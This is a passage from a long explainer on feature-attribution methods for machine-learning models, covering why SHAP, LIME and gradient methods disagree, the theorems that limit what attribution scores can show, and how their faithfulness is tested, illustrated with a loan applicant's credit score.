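Agreement between methods was both highest and lowest on the photographs. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of a picture, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using segments because the methods also differ, but a ranking of many thousands of pixels leaves far more room for small reorderings than a ranking of segments.

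Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, had already found low agreement on text. They compared five attribution methods on two kinds of language model and five datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order. Tau averaged 0.43 for an older recurrent network and 0.11 for a transformer, the design behind current language models. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.11 means that two methods rank about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

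Such numbers can overstate the difference a reader would see. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) shows heat maps of one sentence in which nearly all the methods highlight the word "technically", yet the average tau is 0.01. Tau gives every pair of words equal weight, even though most words barely affect the output and their ranking is close to arbitrary. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) therefore recommends correlating the scores themselves, so that tiny differences between unimportant words hardly count.

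*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that all the SHAP variants it tested on the German loan data had the same top ten features, and LIME shared six of them. The top feature alone was enough to reach 90% of the model's accuracy, so much of the disagreement lower in the rankings concerned features that mattered little. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features averaged over many cases, but ordered those eight differently, with a rank correlation (tau) of 0.43. Their disagreement also involved major features, since LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

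Different settings of the same method can also produce different explanations. With occlusion, for example, changing the size of the grey square can move the highlighted area. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which examines models that detect floods in radar images, counts these differences as disagreement too.

### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

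Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the network trained on the defendants' data. Thirteen were academics and twelve worked in industry. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each person saw five pairs, said how much the two explanations in each pair agreed, and either chose which one to rely on or answered "it depends".

In 68% of responses, the participant said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Krishna and colleagues selected the cases, so this figure doesn't estimate how often methods disagree in practice. According to the main text, they selected for high disagreement, but according to an appendix, they picked the case with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods, which would favour agreement. Participants' judgements followed the measured pattern. Everyone who saw the gradient next to SmoothGrad thought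 the two agreed at least to some extent, and everyone who saw the gradient next to Integrated Gradients thought the two disagreed to some extent.

Participants answered "it depends" 38% of the time. When they did choose, they had clear favourites: KernelSHAP won 67% of the disagreements it appeared in, and the gradient times the input won 7%. Their reasons were mostly of three kinds:

- One method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%).
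- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tables (23%).

The first and third reasons concern the method's reputation rather than the case at hand. Choosing by intuition does take the case into account, but it can defeat the purpose of explaining the model. Users could see from LIME's explanation that the classifier of religious posts was flawed because the listed words looked wrong. A user with a second, more sensible-looking explanation might have preferred that one and kept the classifier.

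Of the 19 participants who also described their daily work, 14 had encountered disagreements there. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or one with a well-documented software package, and five had no way of resolving the conflict. Krishna and colleagues' headline figure, that 86% use ad hoc rules or are unsure what to do, comes from these 12 of the 14. The other two would measure how well each explanation fits the model. That is a better approach, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that choosing among such measures isn't neutral either.

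### When a disagreement means something

The main reply to these findings is that many of the methods compute different quantities, so nobody should expect them to agree. Dana's bank shows this with a model that anyone can read. The gradient of its formula is just the list of coefficients, and the bars in her chart are the coefficients multiplied by her distance from the average:

| Feature | Gradient | Rank | Bar | Rank |
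|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of past loans | +3.5 | 1 | +7 | 3 |
| On-time payment rate | +1 | 2 | −14 | 1 |
| Months since late payment | +0.25 | 3 | −6 | 4 |
| Credit used | −0.2 | tied 4 | −11 | 2 |
| Age | +0.2 | tied 4 | −3 | 5 |

For the top three features, feature agreement is 2/3, sign agreement is 1/3, and rank agreement is 0, as for lists A and B. Yet both columns are exactly right. The payment rate has a positive gradient because raising it would raise Dana's score, and a negative bar because her rate is below average. This probably explains much of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues measured between the gradient and SmoothGrad on one side and Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the input on the other.

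Sarpong and Commey put the point strongly: disagreement is informative only when the methods share a value function, a baseline, a path and a way of perturbing the input. It would be strange, they write, if the gradient and KernelSHAP did agree. They propose a protocol for investigating a disagreement:

1. **Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.** The charts for "good credit" and "bad credit" had opposite signs because they explained opposite outputs. Scores for pixels can't be compared with scores for segments.
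2. **Compare the value functions and baselines.** As the product of two numbers showed, a new baseline alone can change the ranking.
3. **Measure the approximation error.** Run each method again with many more samples or steps and see how far the scores move.
4. **Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks find no difference that explains it.**

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) accounts for random error by running SHAP and LIME repeatedly on the same input, changing only the random seed, and recording how much the scores move. It counts a change as large only if it exceeds 95% of the changes seen across these repeated runs. The same test would work for the third step.

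Some disagreements remain after all the checks. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation still differ on the function that returns the smaller of two numbers, even though the output, features and baseline match and neither result contains sampling error. They differ because they use different rules for dividing credit between features that work together. The protocol can identify this difference but can't determine which rule is better, so someone has to choose.

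The reply is right that a disagreement doesn't prove any method has failed. Krishna and colleagues' figures measure how much the choice of method matters. But the reply is little help to Dana, who would see "What affected your score" above either column. She can't carry out even the first check, because she has no access to the model, the baseline or the software settings. Krishna and colleagues suggest deciding what the explanation is for and then picking the method that does it best. Dana needs the gradient if she wants to know what a small improvement would do, and the bars if she wants to know why she scored below average. This approach settles many cases, but only if someone has asked her what she wants to know.

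### Training models so that explanations agree

Another approach is to change the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, added a penalty for disagreement to the quantity that a neural network minimises during training:

```
loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between two explanations
```

A larger λ gives more weight to agreement. The two explanations were the gradient and Integrated Gradients, and the penalty depended on how well their scores correlated with each other and how well their ranks did.

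With λ at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96% on housing data not used in training. Agreement also rose between methods that were not used in training, for instance from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME. The increased agreement came with some loss of accuracy, which was less than two percentage points on an electricity dataset. The networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets.

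A network could satisfy the penalty by making every explanation equally useless. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that couldn't help any prediction and counted how often an explanation ranked one in its top five. On the electricity data, this happened in 11.8% of LIME explanations for the ordinary network and 9.1% for the network trained to agree. In the worst case, SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data, the rate fell from 43.1% to under 1%. So the explanations still separated useful features from noise, but this is a weak test because it doesn't measure whether they rank the useful features correctly.

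The penalty also made the networks closer to linear. That can't fully explain the improvement, because weight decay, a standard technique, also made them more linear but hardly changed the agreement. Dana's formula shows how this can happen, since it is perfectly linear but its gradient still disagrees with its bars.

This remedy replaces the existing model with another one, which may treat some applicants differently, so it doesn't resolve a disagreement about the original. A bank that can't retrain a purchased model can't use the remedy. Schwarzschild and colleagues also did not test whether people make better judgements with the resulting explanations. A firm willing to give up accuracy for clearer explanations should at least compare the result with a model it can read directly.

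### Averaging the explanations

If retraining isn't an option, a user might combine the available explanations, as one participant in Krishna and colleagues' study proposed. The scores first need a common scale, since SHAP's may be in units of probability and LIME's in changes per standard deviation of a feature. One simple method is to divide each score by the sum of the absolute values of all the scores in its list.

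Doing this to Dana's two columns and taking the average gives:

| Feature | Gradient, rescaled | Bar, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of past loans | +0.68 | +0.17 | +0.43 |
| Credit used | −0.04 | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| On-time payment rate | +0.19 | −0.34 | −0.07 |
| Months since late payment | +0.05 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Age | +0.04 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

Averaging makes the payment rate look like a minor factor, even though it lowered Dana's score more than anything else, because its positive gradient and negative bar nearly cancel out. Both original explanations were correct, but they measured different things. Their averages no longer add up to anything meaningful, and they don't predict the effect of a change.

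Averaging makes sense when the lists are noisy estimates of the same quantity. For example, averaging nine KernelSHAP runs with different random samples reduces the typical error to about a third of that of a single run. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention earlier methods that combined different explainers and improved both stability and pairwise rank agreement. Better agreement is weak evidence of quality, though, because the average of two lists lies halfway between them and tends to agree with each one better than they agree with each other.

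A more cautious way to use several methods is to show where they conflict. *XALIGN* (2026) plots the results of TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME across ranges of each feature. On the German loan data, the methods showed similar patterns for the loan's duration and amount and the state of the applicant's current account, but elsewhere their attributions sometimes differed in direction or size. *XALIGN* treats the conflicting ranges as ones an analyst should investigate before acting on a prediction. This takes the analyst time, but it avoids a false compromise between the methods.

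### Explaining separate regions of the data

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the causes of disagreement. It traces disagreement to interactions between features, which methods divide up differently, and to correlations between features, which make marginal scores differ from conditional ones. If a model had no interactions and its features were independent, all the methods in the framework would agree. Few real models meet these conditions across all the data, but many come close within a limited region.

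Part of their own example shows how it works. A model outputs 3 × X1 × X2, where X1 averages 0 and X2 is either +1 or −1, equally often and independently of X1. For an input with X1 = 2 and X2 = 1, the output is 6. The score for X1 depends on when the calculation reveals its value:

| Rule for scoring X1 | All the data | Only cases with X2 = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect when no other feature is known | 0 | 6 |
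| Shapley value | 3 | 6 |
| Effect when every other feature is known | 6 | 6 |

Where X2 is +1, the model is 3 × X1, so there is no interaction left to divide. GRANITE looks for such regions automatically by trying many ways of splitting the data in two, keeping the split that reduces disagreement most, and repeating this within each part.

Herbinger and colleagues tested whether splitting data into regions reduces disagreement, using hourly rentals from Washington's bike-share system. Demand peaks in the rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so splitting the data by type of day removed much of the disagreement about the effect of the hour. Across three kinds of model and four comparisons, one split left 21% to 42% of the original disagreement on new data. Three levels of splitting, which make at most eight regions, left 2% to 16%.

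These reductions are large, but they are in the quantity that the algorithm was built to minimise. The comparisons paired measures that differ in one respect, such as how they fill in missing features, and did not include LIME against SHAP. GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly. If an effect changes smoothly, GRANITE may need many regions to make the methods agree, and a long list of regions is hard to read.

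Using regions also changes what the scores mean. In the example, X2 has a Shapley value of 3 when the case is compared with all the data, but 0 when it is compared only with cases in its region, because they all have the same X2. X2 still influences the prediction, but that influence now appears in the description of the region instead of the chart. If a bank compared Dana only with applicants who had recently paid late, it could produce more consistent bars, but the late payment itself might almost disappear from them. Dana would need to know which group the bank had compared her with, and why.

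### Is agreement evidence of correctness?

Some researchers have graded new explanation methods by how well they agree with established ones. Neely and colleagues object that this assumes there is a single ideal ranking of the input features and that the established methods are close to it. A ranking compresses a model's behaviour so much that several different rankings may be equally faithful. If two words in a sentence contradict each other, it isn't obvious that either one matters more. They argue that without a known correct answer, a rank correlation shows only that two rankings are similar.

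Methods can also agree because they fail in the same way. On the flat part of the one-input function that rises and then levels off, the gradient, the gradient times the input, and SmoothGrad with a little noise are all zero. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients, with a reference value of 0, both give the input full credit. A majority vote among the five methods would wrongly conclude that the function's only input has no influence.

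Agreement between methods is therefore stronger evidence when the methods are more different. For this reason, Neely and colleagues left comparisons between closely related methods, such as Integrated Gradients and a SHAP variant derived from it, out of their averages. LIME and KernelSHAP both query the model on artificial inputs, so an odd response to those inputs can mislead both. If a gradient method and a perturbation method give the same top features, that is better evidence, because they share fewer sources of error. According to *XALIGN*, agreement across methods suggests that a pattern isn't an artefact of one technique, but doesn't prove that the relationship the model has learned is correct or causal.

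If two procedures are supposed to estimate the same quantity and their results differ by more than random error, at least one of them is wrong. But two methods called "SHAP" don't necessarily estimate the same quantity. Neely and colleagues found an average tau of only 0.28 between two SHAP variants for neural networks, and concluded that users can't treat them as interchangeable.

Agreement between models is different from agreement between explanations of one model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared explanations of equally accurate models and found that the more these models agreed, the closer their explanations tended to be to the process that had generated the data. This supports using agreement as a clue about the world, provided the analyst trains several models. One model isn't enough because models that make the same predictions can have substantially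 different attributions, as Thackshanaramana (2026) found across 24 datasets in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*. Models of the same type mostly agreed with each other, while models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models, agreed much less. If an analyst trains five tree-based models and they all rank income first, the ranking may therefore reflect the type of model more than the importance of income.

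Someone with an interest in the outcome can exploit the remaining freedom to choose an explanation. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that a malicious practitioner could pick whichever one best justifies an unfair decision. Dana's bank could do this without reporting any false numbers. If it preferred not to discuss her credit use, it could publish the gradient, where that feature ties for last, instead of the bars, where it comes second.

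## Can any attribution method be proved right?

Agreement between methods can't show that any of them is correct, but a proof might. The best-known candidate is the uniqueness theorem for Shapley values. It is sound, but it proves something narrower than the correctness of an explanation, and later theorems show that some attribution scores reveal little about a model's behaviour.

### What the uniqueness theorem proves

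Two features are enough to see why Shapley's conditions allow only one answer. Take the product x1 × x2 at (2, 3) again, with the baseline (1, 1). Revealing x1 alone adds 1 to the output, revealing x2 alone adds 2, and revealing both adds 5. This is the same as playing three smaller games at once:

| Payoff | Condition | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 is known | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | x2 is known | 0 | 2 |
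| 2 | both are known | 1 | 1 |
| **5** | | **2** | **3** |

A feature that never changes the payoff gets nothing, which determines the split in the first two games. Interchangeable features get equal shares, which determines the split in the third. Shares in separate games add together, so the scores must be (2, 3). The same argument works for any number of features.

Lundberg and Lee restated the result using a condition called consistency, which says that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are known. They concluded that any additive method not based on Shapley values either breaks this condition or produces scores that don't add up to the prediction.

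The theorem does not specify which value function to use, as the product's two baselines showed. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva also note this in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026).

It also leaves open whether anyone needs a division with these properties. The gradient's scores don't add up to the prediction, but they correctly describe the effect of a tiny change. If Dana wants to know what another loan would do, she has no obvious reason to care whether her scores add up to the prediction.

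### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether someone who sees only the scores can work out how a model responds to a change. The journal PNAS published the work in 2024. Their main theorem has three conditions:

- **The method is complete and linear.** Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over the baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Marginal SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for suitably smooth models.
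- **The models can be fairly complicated.** They must be able to behave in any way the user wants to test near the input, and follow straight lines that bend elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this.
- **The baseline extends beyond the range of interest.** If the baseline is the training data, one example outside that range is enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on how well a user can tell from attribution scores which of two behaviours a model has near an input, such as whether its output rises or falls with a feature. No rule for reading the scores can guarantee that its success rates on rising and falling models add up to more than 100%. A coin flip already reaches that total, since it is right half the time about each kind of model. So does always answering "rises", which is right every time about rising models and never about falling ones.

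A model with one feature shows why. If the feature's value is 5 and the baseline is 8, completeness requires the feature's score to equal the model's output at 5 minus its output at 8.

| Model | Output at 4 | Output at 5 | Output at 6 | Output at 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 11 | 4 | +6 |
| B | 11 | 10 | 9 | 4 | +6 |
| C | 9 | 10 | 11 | 16 | −6 |

Models A and B both get a score of +6, but around 5 A rises and B falls. If a rule answers "rises" 70% of the time when the score is +6, it is right about A 70% of the time and about B 30% of the time. Models A and C behave identically between 4 and 6 but get opposite scores. The full proof constructs such models for any two behaviours and any score by adjusting the function outside the range of interest until the average over the baseline gives the chosen score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

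### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem limits what users can infer from methods that meet its two requirements, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey incorrectly write that it proves no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

"No better than guessing" is also a statement about guarantees. It means that every rule fails for some models in the class, though a rule could still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examine average performance, using the models a × xⁿ − x, where a is a random number. They ask whether the sign of the score at x = 1 correctly shows if the output is rising or falling there. For a range of baselines, the sign is wrong in 25% to 50% of cases. Most of these models are falling at x = 1, and by the formulas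 in the proof, someone who ignored the score and always answered "falls" would be wrong at most 2.3 percentage points more often. In experiments with real data, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were also mostly close to guessing.

If the user knows that the model is linear, the scores do reveal how it behaves. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, which is linear but not complete. The gradient reliably detects whether the model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. The theorem also doesn't cover conditional SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result to hold. Complete and linear methods still fail when there is a limit on how steep the model can be.

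They advise defining the task precisely and then querying the model. To find out whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray, a developer can change the watermark's pixels at random many times and see whether the output moves. If the output can't change too abruptly, any substantial response covers a region of inputs, and random trials will eventually land in it. For ten pixels and a model of limited steepness, about 20,000 runs detect a response of the chosen size more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach soon becomes impractical. Testing a single feature can be easy. To learn what a seventh loan would do to Dana's score, the bank only has to replace the 6 with a 7 and run the model again.

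### Eight methods as local approximations

The gradient succeeds at small changes because that is the neighbourhood it describes. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this idea to eight methods. In their account, each method fits a linear model to the original model over some set of altered inputs, and the methods differ in how they alter the inputs and measure the error:

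| How the inputs change | What the linear model has to match | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to each feature | Outputs | C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs |
| The same | Gradients | SmoothGrad, and the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero |
| The whole input scaled by a number from 0 to 1 | Gradients | Integrated Gradients, and gradient times input as the scaling approaches 1 |
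| Features switched on and off | Outputs | LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, with different weights |

Grad-CAM doesn't fit the scheme.

If a model squares its one input, and that input is currently 1, the gradient corresponds to a line with slope 2 through the current output, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 corresponds to a line with slope 1 through the same point. When the input changes to 1.1, the model outputs 1.21. The gradient line predicts 1.2 and the Integrated Gradients line predicts 1.1, so the gradient is closer. When the input changes to 0, the model outputs 0. The gradient line predicts −1 and the Integrated Gradients line predicts 0, so Integrated Gradients is exactly right.

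Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem generalises this. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve. It therefore makes no sense to search for the best explanation without first specifying the neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues' result is harsher in one respect, because it concerns failures right around the input the user asked about, not just elsewhere.

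If the model is linear, that smallest error is zero and a perfect explanation is possible. Han and colleagues use this exception to select methods. A method passes if it recovers the original model whenever that model is simple enough to recover. For continuous inputs, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass because they return the coefficients of a linear model. The other five methods return each coefficient multiplied by the input and fail, though a small change to the formula fixes this for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

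The on/off methods have a deeper problem with continuous inputs. If a model outputs the sine of its input and the input is π, the output is 0 whether the feature is kept at π or set to 0, so these methods miss the rise and fall in between. They do suit binary features. For inputs with several discrete values, Han and colleagues recommend none of the eight methods and suggest designing a new one.

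The rule ranks the coefficients above the bars in Dana's chart as an explanation of the bank's formula, because it is based on the assumption that an explanation is for predicting outputs for other inputs. It is a useful check for users who share that purpose, but they still have to choose how large a neighbourhood they care about.

### Can Shapley scores rank irrelevant features first?

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, base a different objection on logic. They look for minimal sets of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if dropping any feature from it would lose the guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

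Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two features, each 0 or 1:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (the prediction to explain) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The output is 1 whenever x1 is 1, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant. The Shapley calculation, with all four rows equally likely, starts from the average output of 0.75. Revealing x1 first raises this by 0.25, to 1. Revealing x2 first raises it to 1.25, and revealing x1 afterwards lowers it by 0.25, to 1. The two changes from revealing x1 average to 0, so x1 scores 0. Revealing the irrelevant x2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so x2 scores the average, 0.25.

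*Explainability is Not a Game*, the version in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a similar model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a college's students do. The model predicts one activity for every honours student and uses household and subject only for the others. For an honours student from the city who studies science, Létoffé and colleagues calculate a score of 0 for honours status and −0.5 for subject.

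To see how common this is, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the function's 16 inputs. This figure overstates how often the problem occurs, because a single input is enough for a function to be counted. Across all the inputs, it occurred about 10% of the time, and an irrelevant feature ranked above every other feature in only 0.16% of cases. Most of these functions also look nothing like a trained model. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for any number of yes/no features, but it doesn't show how often users will encounter them.

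*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), a later paper by the same critics, traces the problem specifically to the value function, not to Shapley's way of dividing the total. The proposed replacement gives a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-feature example, this changes the scores from (0, 0.25) to (1, 0). However, the new value functions are at least as hard to compute as the old one.

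There is also a case for the original scores. Shapley's condition gives zero only to a feature that never changes the payoff, and x2 does change the expected output when x1 is unknown. The score of 0.25 correctly describes x2's part in moving the output from the average to 1. It misleads readers who take it to mean that the prediction depends on x2. Relevance is also limited, because it doesn't measure how much each feature matters. In Dana's formula, changing any feature changes her exact score, so all five are relevant.

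### Newer theorems

Two recent results extend the limits to other methods and other meanings of "right". In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask whether an explanation narrows down the model's possible predictions for other cases more than the prediction alone does. Marginal SHAP fails even this weak requirement for decision trees of unlimited depth. Its scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one value with the case being explained. A deep enough tree can therefore give almost any outputs to a finite group of other applicants without changing Dana's chart.

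The same scores become informative if the tree's depth has a known limit. Gradients are informative if there is a limit on how quickly the slope can change, but not otherwise. A counterfactual, meaning an example that gets a different decision, is uninformative for unrestricted trees if it isn't guaranteed to be the nearest such example. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying information about the model's simplicity or stability along with the explanation. Their negative results, like the impossibility theorem, assume that any model in the class is possible, however strange, so a user with good reason to expect a smooth model may learn more.

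*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on rankings of correlated features, and the program Lean has checked the proof. In the example of the hospital with two copies of each temperature, one model uses only the first copy and another uses only the second, and they predict equally well. A faithful ranking puts the first copy on top for one model and the second on top for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it ranks neither copy above the other. Reporting a tie would be reasonable here, but most charts don't offer that option.

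### Which questions are affected

| What the user wants to know | What the theorems imply | A more direct way to find out |
|---|---|---|
| How does the gap from the baseline divide among the features? | Shapley values answer this, for a stated value function | None needed |
| Would raising this feature raise the output? | SHAP and Integrated Gradients guarantee no answer for complicated models | Change the feature and rerun the model |
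| Does the model ignore this feature? | A score of zero doesn't establish this | Try many values of the feature |
| Which facts were enough to produce this decision? | Ordinary SHAP scores can point to the wrong ones | Search for sets of features that guarantee the decision |
| Which of two correlated measurements matters more? | Equally good models may give opposite answers | Compare several models and allow ties |

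People already use attribution scores to answer the questions for which the scores are unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival. That may have been true, but the scores couldn't guarantee it. The direct methods need access to the model, which those researchers and Dana's bank have but Dana does not.

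## How are faithfulness and stability tested, and what do the tests show?

The theorems show what can go wrong for some possible model. Finding out how often it goes wrong in practice takes experiments, which are difficult because nobody knows the true scores for a trained network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) remark in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what was important to a model would have no need to estimate it. Most tests therefore check explanations indirectly, on the assumption that removing a feature that matters should make a difference.

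### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test replaces features with a neutral value, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. If the features ranked highest do affect the output most, the output falls quickly and the area under the output curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores features in the same order, so a large area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

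The neutral value matters a great deal. For the product x1 × x2 at (2, 3), where the output is 6:

| Neutral values for (x1, x2) | Output without x1 | Output without x2 | Ranking the test favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | x2 first |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 4 | x1 first |

Replacing the features with zeros gives no ranking. Replacing each with one lowers the output by 3 for x1 and by 4 for x2, so the Shapley values from baseline (1, 1) score well and the gradient scores badly. The last row shows the reverse. The test therefore depends on a hidden choice of baseline, as the explanation does, and tends to favour explanations that use the same baseline.

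Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. They deleted patches of the scans in four ways. Three painted over the patch, and the fourth, attention masking, made the network skip it. The areas under the deletion curves for some of their methods were as follows, with lower numbers better:

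| How they deleted a patch | Random order | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely dark value | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| Extremely bright value | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The ranking of methods changes with the type of deletion, as Poolpol and colleagues emphasise, but the changes at the top are tiny and well within the margins of error. The type of deletion has a much larger effect on whether the test can distinguish a heat map from chance. With the extremely dark value, deleting patches in random order did about as well as following the best map, probably because the blackened scans were so unlike real ones that the network lost confidence whichever patches were missing. With attention masking, all the methods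 in the table clearly beat random order. The network was right only 57% of the time, and nobody yet knows whether the ranking would hold for a stronger one.

A heat map can also score well without explaining anything. Average Drop, a common measure for heat maps, is how much confidence the network loses when only the highlighted part of an image is kept. A map that highlights the entire image evenly leaves the image unchanged, so the network loses no confidence. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that researchers added a penalty for complex maps to prevent this, but constructs naive maps that do well on both measures.

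### Removing features and retraining

In a deletion test, a network trained on ordinary photographs is shown images with grey holes in them. Hooker and colleagues argued that its accuracy may fall because these images are unfamiliar, rather than because information was lost. Their alternative, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A better ranking should produce a larger drop in accuracy.

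Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, cut the original network's accuracy from 77% to 0.5%. Networks retrained on the damaged images reached 64%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar inputs.

They also built a small dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

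The gradient, Integrated Gradients and a related method called guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking on three photo datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better. ROAR became a standard benchmark, but later work has cast doubt on both the test and this result.

One weakness of ROAR is that it evaluates a new model, so it measures how much information about the answer remains in the data. In the hospital example with two copies of each temperature, the original model uses only the first copy, so an explanation that credits the second is wrong. But if either copy is deleted, the retrained model uses the other, so the wrong explanation gets the same score as one that correctly credits the first. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy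 is gone, so they measure it at several levels of deletion.

The retrained network can also learn to classify images from the position of the holes, for example if a method tends to highlight the top of cat pictures and the bottom of dog pictures. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a remedy called ROAD, which fills the holes with noisy estimates so that their outlines are hard to detect. According to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), ROAD's developers had noticed that ROAR ranked methods differently depending on whether it removed the most or the least important pixels first.

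*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) found a flaw in the original comparison. Integrated Gradients gives some pixels negative scores, and removing pixels from the highest score to the lowest leaves those until last, so a retrained network can still learn from them. Squaring the scores or taking their variance makes them all positive, so pixels with strong negative scores are removed early. Part of the two winning methods' apparent advantage may therefore come from how they treat signs. The paper favours retraining on only the highest-ranked pixels, which Hooker and colleagues had mentioned as an alternative in an appendix. It finds that this version separates good methods from bad ones and suffers less distortion.

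### Models with known answers

Researchers can check explanations against known contributions by writing the model themselves. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, generated 2,000 random formulas, each a sum of terms, and compared each term's true contribution with what five explanation methods reported. KernelSHAP came closest to the true contributions. The methods generally became less accurate as the formulas gained features and interactions.

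They repeated the comparison with additive models and specially structured neural networks trained on real data. They measured error as cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of contributions point the same way and 1 when they are unrelated. On records of criminal defendants, KernelSHAP's error was close to zero for both kinds of model, while LIME's was 0.78 for the additive model and 0.06 for the network.

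Carmichael and Scheirer's comparison favored KernelSHAP. When a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly its term minus the term's average, and they added the true average back before comparing. For such a model, KernelSHAP would therefore match the correct contributions apart from sampling error. LIME estimates a slope. For a term x² at x = 1, the slope is 2, and multiplying it by the input gives 2, though the term contributes 1. The comparison counts this as a large error, but it is one only if the user wanted contributions. Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that a conditional version of SHAP did worse than the ordinary one on the real data. But they took the correct contributions from the model's formula, so a method that spreads credit over correlated features was bound to score worse.

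The averages on the synthetic formulas also cover different sets of formulas, because KernelSHAP managed to explain 91% of them and LIME only 39%.

Carmichael and Scheirer say that their framework can expose a bad method but can't prove that a method is faithful for all models. The framework is still useful because there is little reason to trust a method on a network if it fails on a formula anyone can check. *XAI-Units* (2025) continues this approach with unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on software. It argues that measures without known answers usually give only a rough comparison of methods.

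### Randomising the model

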